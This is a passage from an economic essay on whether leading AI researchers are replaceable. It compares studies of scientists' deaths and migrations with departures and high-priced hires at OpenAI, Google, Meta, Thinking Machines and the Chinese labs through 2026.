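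According to another version of the paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of a department's staff mattered a great deal to how its doctoral students fared, but not to how its professors did. This agrees with Gofman and Jin's finding about students whose AI professors had left.

The remaining professors published as much as before, but their departments published less without the scientists they had lost. Waldinger's second paper, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), compares the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientific staff reduced a department's output four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Losing star scientists did the most harm, because they attract other successful scientists. *War and Science in Ukraine*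 similarly attributes most of the fall in Ukrainian research during the current war to the loss of people, although 22 percent of the country's top universities have suffered physical damage.

But a lasting loss to a department isn't necessarily a loss to the field. If Google Brain lost Sutskever and then failed to attract three young researchers who would have joined to work with him, those three probably went to OpenAI or somewhere similar. German universities also had unusual difficulty replacing people, because most vacant posts stayed open for some time and the government had ruled out many of the best candidates. DeepMind was in a much better position because it hired more people than it lost.

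### When scientists arrive

Economists have also studied countries that gained scientists, which is closer to a lab bringing newcomers into frontier research. Two well-known studies of the United States had different findings.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians emigrated. Soviet mathematicians had concentrated on some specialities and neglected others, so the economists could compare Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose work didn't. Americans with the most overlap published less afterwards and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for this decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total number of papers.

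Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied the Jewish chemists who fled Germany for the United States after 1933. They compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from people new to those fields, while inventors already working in them did not become more productive.

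The most likely reason for the difference is the number of jobs. Universities had a roughly fixed number of posts in mathematics, so when a Soviet mathematician got one, an American didn't. In the supply-and-demand model, fixed posts mean that *d* is zero. Employers don't create jobs when good people become easier to hire, so each newcomer displaces somebody. Chemical companies could hire more inventors if the émigrés' subjects looked profitable, and inventors were free to change subjects. This explanation isn't proven, since patents and papers measure different things and the two events were sixty years apart.

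This kind of displacement also affects whether backfilling adds researchers to the field. If Google had a fixed number of research posts and filled a vacancy with a doctoral student it could not otherwise have hired, the field would gain a researcher, but if Google was already hiring every capable student, the departure would add nobody.

### How far this applies to AI labs

None of these scientists worked at an AI lab, and the years from 2015 to 2020 differed from the settings above in several ways.

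The payroll records showed that American industry was adding AI researchers quickly, so established researchers were much less likely than American mathematicians to lose their jobs to newcomers. That growth raises the estimate of how much the labs enlarged the field, but it also means that Google would have hired some of the people who replaced OpenAI's recruits even if those recruits had stayed.

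A researcher who moves to a rival can still answer emails and meet her old colleagues at conferences, so they should lose less than the co-authors of someone who has died. The loss could still be substantial. Many of the scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany were working abroad, and their co-authors still lost 13 percent or more, though keeping in touch with an exile was presumably harder than writing to a friend at OpenAI. If newcomers stay out of a subject because a famous researcher dominates it, they also have little reason to enter when she changes employers. Both the damage and the entry of newcomers should therefore be smaller than after a death.

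The labs published a lot, so former colleagues lost less when researchers left to join them, and outsiders could learn the methods more easily. Both effects are reasons to raise the estimate of how much the labs enlarged the field. The same argument suggests that departures have hurt rivals more since the labs became secretive.

**Computing power was scarce.** Azoulay and colleagues, in the study of fields, expected insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive equipment, because insiders control access to it. They tested this roughly by separating the fields that relied most on clinical trials, which are expensive to organise. The results were similar in size, but there were too few such fields to be sure. A biologist can simply start work on a new protein, but by 2018 a university physicist needed a company's processors to train a very large model. This scarcity lowers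 the estimate of how many outsiders would have filled a gap without being hired, and makes it more likely that Google's replacements already worked for Google.

Against that, a researcher who leaves Google leaves its processors behind, so her successor can start with everything she had, while she has to start again. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, studied scientists who lost equipment in laboratory accidents and similar events. Those who lost generic equipment recovered, but the output of those who lost equipment and materials built up for their own research remained lower. Processors are generic, and OpenAI could buy more once it had the money. Software that a researcher had spent years adapting to her experiments inside Google was harder to replace. Losing it lowers the term *a* for recruits from rival labs, at least in their first year or two.

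**Most recruits were not yet stars.** The stars in the study of fields died at a median age of 61, whereas many of OpenAI's first recruits were finishing doctorates, and few had dominated a subject long enough to keep anyone out of it. In that study, the entry of outsiders was small and statistically uncertain after the deaths of less-cited stars, and in the earlier study, the co-authors of less-cited stars also lost little. The estimates of both damage and renewal should therefore be close to zero for most of the labs' recruits, and what matters is whether their old employers replaced them. The larger estimates may apply to Sutskever and a few others.

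These studies also suggest a loss that the accounting rule left out. Suppose each of the 60 people the invented lab took from rivals left behind three regular co-authors who each produced 0.9 units. If the co-authors' output fell by 5 percent, as it did in the American study for papers written without the star, the loss would be about 8 units. If it fell by 13 percent, as among the German physicists, the loss would be 21 units. With backfilling, the lab's total effect would then be between 49 and 62 units instead of the 70 calculated earlier.

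The higher estimate is probably too high for most recruits, because it treats each of them as a recent co-author whose departure ends the partnership. It also assumes that the three co-authors stayed where they were. Labs often hired people who already knew each other, and co-authors who left together kept working together.

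## What happened when AI labs lost or bought leading researchers

Nobody has yet studied AI labs as carefully as economists have studied the deaths of biologists and the exile of German chemists. But several labs have lost famous researchers, others have paid very large sums to hire them, and each move roughly tests how replaceable the researchers are. If they were nearly irreplaceable, the lab they left should fall behind its rivals for several generations of models, even with equal computing power, and the lab that hired them should pull ahead. A lab that never hired anyone famous should also struggle to get near the frontier, however much it spends.

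People often leave labs that are already in trouble, which makes departures look more damaging than they are. Cases where a lab keeps its position among competitors after losing its best-known people are therefore more informative, although a bigger computing budget can hide some of the damage.

### OpenAI after the Anthropic split

OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders at the end of 2020 but still finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, according to *Is OpenAI OK?*, and released it in March 2023. Anthropic released Claude, its first model, in the same week, and GPT-4 was stronger.

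The split may have slowed OpenAI down. Fifteen months passed between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and another 27 before GPT-4 finished training. But GPT-4 was much more expensive to train, so it would probably have taken longer anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much of the extra time the departures caused.

Gwern's account implies that OpenAI should have declined once the five people he credited had left. Amodei, Kaplan and Christiano had left by early 2021, Sutskever left in May 2024 and Radford at the end of that year. Almost two years later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on a combined index of AI tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Gwern's theory is hard to test because it allows for a slow decline.

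OpenAI also kept nearly all of its less famous staff. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, almost everyone at the company signed a letter supporting him. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) checked 702 of the signatories against public career data ten months later and found that only 41, or 6 percent, had left. By then only three of the 11 co-founders remained, counting Brockman, who was on leave. The true departure rate was probably somewhat higher, since profiles go out of date and many of the best-known leavers hadn't signed the letter. Even so, most of the people who knew how to run OpenAI's computers and train its models had presumably stayed. OpenAI's record is therefore much better evidence of how a lab copes without some of its leaders than of what would happen if a whole team left.

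### Google and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper with seven others. He left in 2021 with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, to start Character.AI, whose users chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters, according to RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI* (2026). His seven co-authors had also left Google by the end of 2023, one for OpenAI and most of the others for start-ups.

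Google could still train very large models without Shazeer. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. But it released no rival to ChatGPT until 2023, and its first Gemini models came only that December. Losing irreplaceable people could explain the delay, but Google evidently still had enough people who could build large models. Gwern's explanation, that big companies feared the bad publicity a chatbot might bring, fits at least as well.

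Google had also published the transformer, so its rivals didn't need the inventors. OpenAI built GPT-3 without any of the eight.

In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas through an agreement with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. That sum was for the agreement with the whole company, not for Shazeer alone. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, and in November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro. According to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Tencent, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Gemini 3 Pro had been the strongest model in the world at the time. By July 2026 the same firm thought Google had fallen far behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

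Shazeer, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's best-known leaders, were at Google for nearly all of both periods. Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI only in June 2026. Their presence can't explain why Google was ahead in November and behind by the following summer. SemiAnalysis blamed how Google allocated its computing power and the loss of many reinforcement learning researchers. If it was right about the researchers, people few outsiders had heard of mattered more to Google than its best-known leaders.

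### Meta's hiring drive

After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta tried to return to the frontier by hiring leading researchers. In July it began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered researchers as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and Mark Zuckerberg visited some of them at home. Those who joined included Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI; Ruoming Pang, who had overseen Apple's AI models; and Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

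The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and a stronger one, Muse Wonder, that autumn. How well the drive worked depends on the test. On Artificial Analysis's index, Muse Wonder was nine points behind Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). On Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, it came fourth in late November, 16 points behind Carbon, according to 杨 (2026) in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Carbon's answer to Muse Wonder's about 52% of the time.

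Meta's improvement is some evidence that buying leading researchers helps. But Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and by 2026 it had become easier for everyone to build a model as good as the best of 2025. No company had the same computers without such a hiring drive, so there is no direct comparison to show how much the hiring contributed.

Losing researchers to Meta did little visible harm to OpenAI. Wei and Chung left only weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so they had probably finished most of their work on it. More than a year later, OpenAI was still at the top of the field.

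Apple looks more like an employer that lost someone it couldn't replace. It declined to match Meta's offer to Pang, and in 2026 it gave up competing and went "all in on Gemini", in the words of the Birchtree blog post *How cooked is Gemini?* (2026). But Apple's models were already far behind when Pang left, which may be one reason he went.

### Famous founders with fewer computers

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab opened in February 2025 with many well-known people, including John Schulman as chief scientist, according to Verdict (2026). Investors put in $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. By January 2026 the company had released one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt an existing model to a particular task, but no large model of its own.

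Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a former OpenAI researcher who said the moves were mainly about money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Nobody can measure how much the departures hurt Thinking Machines, because it had no earlier model to compare with its later work. Nobody can isolate what the three returning researchers added to OpenAI's next models either, because OpenAI had thousands of staff by then.

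Other start-ups with well-known founders had similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta and had released no model by January 2026. H Company, a French start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had also lost three of its five founders. A well-known founder and a billion dollars evidently don't guarantee that a company will reach the frontier within a year or two. Anthropic, though, took more than two years to release its first model, and Sutskever had warned that he might not release anything until he made a safety breakthrough.

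### Google's losses in the summer of 2026

Google lost several leading researchers in three months of 2026. Nolan reports that within a day of Shazeer's announcement in June, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic, and that two fellow AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. On 5 August, Dean, Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google had just put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini 4. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that both of Gemini's technical co-leads quit on the same day.

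Two days later, SemiAnalysis wrote that "for all intents and purposes" DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and put Google's chance of regaining the lead at roughly zero. Birchtree found this overdramatic, since Google could release something impressive any day.

Google did so within two months. It began releasing the Gemini 4 models at the end of September. One of them took first place on the index on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By late November, Gemini 4 models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking.

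The forecast clearly failed here, but the result hardly tests replaceability, because Google had started work on Gemini 4 long before August. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the gains came from bets his teams had made six or seven months earlier, according to an Arabic version of the interview (موريس, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). His teams would therefore have made those bets in about April or May, when Shazeer, Jumper, Dean, Vinyals and Le were all still at Google. Kavukcuoglu also said that the departures had not affected operations, though any lab head would be expected to say that. The first proper test will be the models that Google designs entirely after August 2026.

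Google may still benefit from these people's work. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, and Google Cloud supplies its computers, according to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026).

The evidence from the AlphaFold team is also inconclusive. Thirteen of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. But DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other work in the year before July 2026, so any slowdown in its protein research would be as likely to come from those moves as from the departures.

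### Labs without the famous names

Kahn and Goldman write that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built models to rival those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind without competing for the same people. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, hired mainly in China. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

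Chinese models have had mixed results against American ones. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 on Artificial Analysis's test of office work, ahead of Muse Wonder at 1659 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 1609. On Artificial Analysis's full index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Carbon scored 59, but that comparison favors Google because V4.1 Flash costs about a thirteenth as much per task. American limits on chip exports have also left Chinese labs with fewer advanced processors, which could explain a gap between the countries even if their researchers were equally good.

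DeepSeek and Moonshot show that people unknown in California could get close to the frontier after others had reached it. They could read the published papers and study the finished models, so their success doesn't show that they would have got there without that earlier work. They also had some ties to well-known researchers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and wrote papers with Quoc Le.

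Fame is also a poor measure of ability. DeepSeek's researchers may include people as able as Shazeer whom no American company had noticed. If so, particular famous researchers would be replaceable, though talent would matter as much as ever. In the supply-and-demand model, *s*, the response of supply to pay, would be larger than we would estimate from a list of Silicon Valley's favourites, because more people can do the work than the leading labs usually consider.

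### Does the pattern appear?

| Move | Next major models at the old employer | Next major models at the new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, end of 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude, March 2023 |
| Shazeer leaves Google, 2021 | PaLM, April 2022; Gemini, December 2023 | Character.AI's chatbots |
| Shazeer returns to Google, August 2024 | No frontier model from Character.AI | Gemini 2.0, December 2024; Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
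| Wei and Chung leave OpenAI for Meta, mid-2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz leave Thinking Machines for OpenAI, January 2026 | No large model before they left | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Shazeer, Jumper, Dean, Vinyals and Le leave Google, summer 2026 | Gemini 4, from September 2026 | Too early to judge |

No leading lab in the table fell behind for several model generations after losing its best-known people. Google came closest, in 2022 and 2023. Apple is not in the table, but its retreat looks similar. Both cases have other explanations.

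Anthropic's rise is the best evidence that leading researchers mattered. Its seven founders started with no computers and no product, and within six years the company was competing with OpenAI for first place. OpenAI also remained strong, as we would expect if it had replaced the founders with capable people. If their departure had only moved ability from one lab to the other, OpenAI should have got worse as Anthropic got better. However, the enormous growth in investment would have helped both companies in any case.

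All of these cases share four weaknesses as evidence of how much losing researchers hurts a lab. Computing budgets grew throughout, and doubling a lab's processors can mask much of the effect of lost skill. Alphabet alone expects to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Labs could also learn from what others had published, including work by the people they had lost. Most of the staff stayed. Finally, companies had planned their next releases before the departures, so the first model released after a prominent researcher leaves is often partly that person's work.

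All four make departures look less harmful than they were. The cases are therefore evidence against the strong claim that a lab can't recover for years after losing a handful of leaders, but they can't rule out a delay of a few months. Some critics of the labs guess that Anthropic brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, an effect too small for this kind of evidence to detect.

### What an enormous pay offer measures

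Meta offered some leading researchers $300 million, which seems odd if they are so easy to replace. The simplest explanation is that Meta was paying for an advantage over its rivals, which doesn't benefit the field as a whole.

For example, suppose two labs each expect to finish their next model in a year, give or take about a month, and the first to finish will gain customers worth $10 billion in profit. Each lab has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. A particular researcher would let either lab finish a week earlier, raising that lab's chance to 55 percent and lowering the other's to 45 percent.

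Each lab's chance of winning the $10 billion is 10 percentage points higher if it hires her than if its rival does, so each would pay her up to $1 billion if it had to. If she had never worked in AI, one of the two labs would still have won the $10 billion, and the first model would have arrived about four days later on average. The delay is that short because she speeds up only one of the labs, and that lab wins only a little over half the time.

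The example leaves out anything she might invent that other labs would copy. A researcher who discovers something like the transformer is worth far more to the field than to her employer, so her pay might understate her value. Companies rarely know in advance who will make such a discovery, and none paid the transformer's eight inventors in 2017 as though it had known.

Large offers are some evidence that leading researchers are hard to replace. A company wouldn't pay $300 million for one person if it could find someone nearly as good for $3 million. But it may also be paying for things that only matter in a race, such as knowledge of a competitor's methods, friends the recruit might bring along, or harm to a rival. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that OpenAI hired from Thinking Machines partly to disrupt that company's search for investors.

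Salaries are also small compared with the cost of computers. A package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, less than a twentieth of 1 percent of what Alphabet plans to spend on AI in 2026. If a researcher made $205 billion of equipment even 0.1 percent more useful, she would add $205 million of value. A slightly less capable researcher might add $180 million for much less money, but a company in a hurry may not want to spend six months finding out whether that is true.

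Facebook was paying Tulloch $800,000 a year in 2016. In 2025 he turned down a package from the same company that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, but he changed his mind a few months later. Spread over six years, the bonuses would come to about 300 times his earlier pay each year. He had no doubt become a better researcher in those nine years, but the likely reward for winning the AI race had grown much more.

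Share prices are another measure of the same private value. Alphabet lost between $250 billion and $270 billion in market value on 22 June 2026, the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves, according to Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026). Attributing the whole loss to their moves would value the two men at an average of at least $125 billion each.

Investors had other worries that day. Alphabet's spending on AI was reducing its cash, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just suggested that AI models were becoming commodities. Alphabet's share price had also been falling since mid-May. In October it fell about twice as much in a single day when investors objected to the company's spending plans, although no well-known researcher had just left.

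Even the part of June's fall that the departures caused wouldn't measure a loss to the field. Investors may have taken the exits as a sign that insiders had lost confidence in Gemini, which would be news about Google rather than about Shazeer's abilities. If investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to gain the customers Google lost, the fall reflected a transfer between companies. Neither rival had publicly traded shares in June, so there was no share price to show a matching gain.

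### Easier to replace, more expensive to hire

Individual AI researchers have probably become much easier to replace since OpenAI opened. When Altman proposed hiring from "the top ~50" people in 2015, each was 2 percent of the group. Two percent of the 20,900 people in Zeki Data's count for 2026 is more than 400. The comparison is rough, since the first group contains only top researchers and many people in the second have never led a large training run. But several thousand of them have probably worked on one, and hardly anyone had before 2018.

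The scarce skill has also changed. Between 2015 and 2020, someone had to guess that training much larger models would work, persuade an employer to pay for it, and solve engineering problems few people had seen before. After GPT-3 succeeded, it was common knowledge that training larger models worked. In 2024, Gwern still thought judgement mattered for finding better methods, and the people with the best judgement may be as rare as ever.

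Secrecy makes an experienced researcher more valuable to a latecomer such as Meta than to the lab she leaves. The details of how a company trained its leading model now often exist only in its internal records and in the memories of the people who did the work. A lab that loses one of those people still has the records, but a lab trying to catch up may have few ways to learn those details except by hiring one of them.

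The change raises *c*, the term in the accounting rule for the work of whoever fills the vacated job. Google could not hire anyone comparable to Sutskever when he left in 2015, but many people could, after some training, do the job of a Google engineer who moves to Anthropic in 2026.
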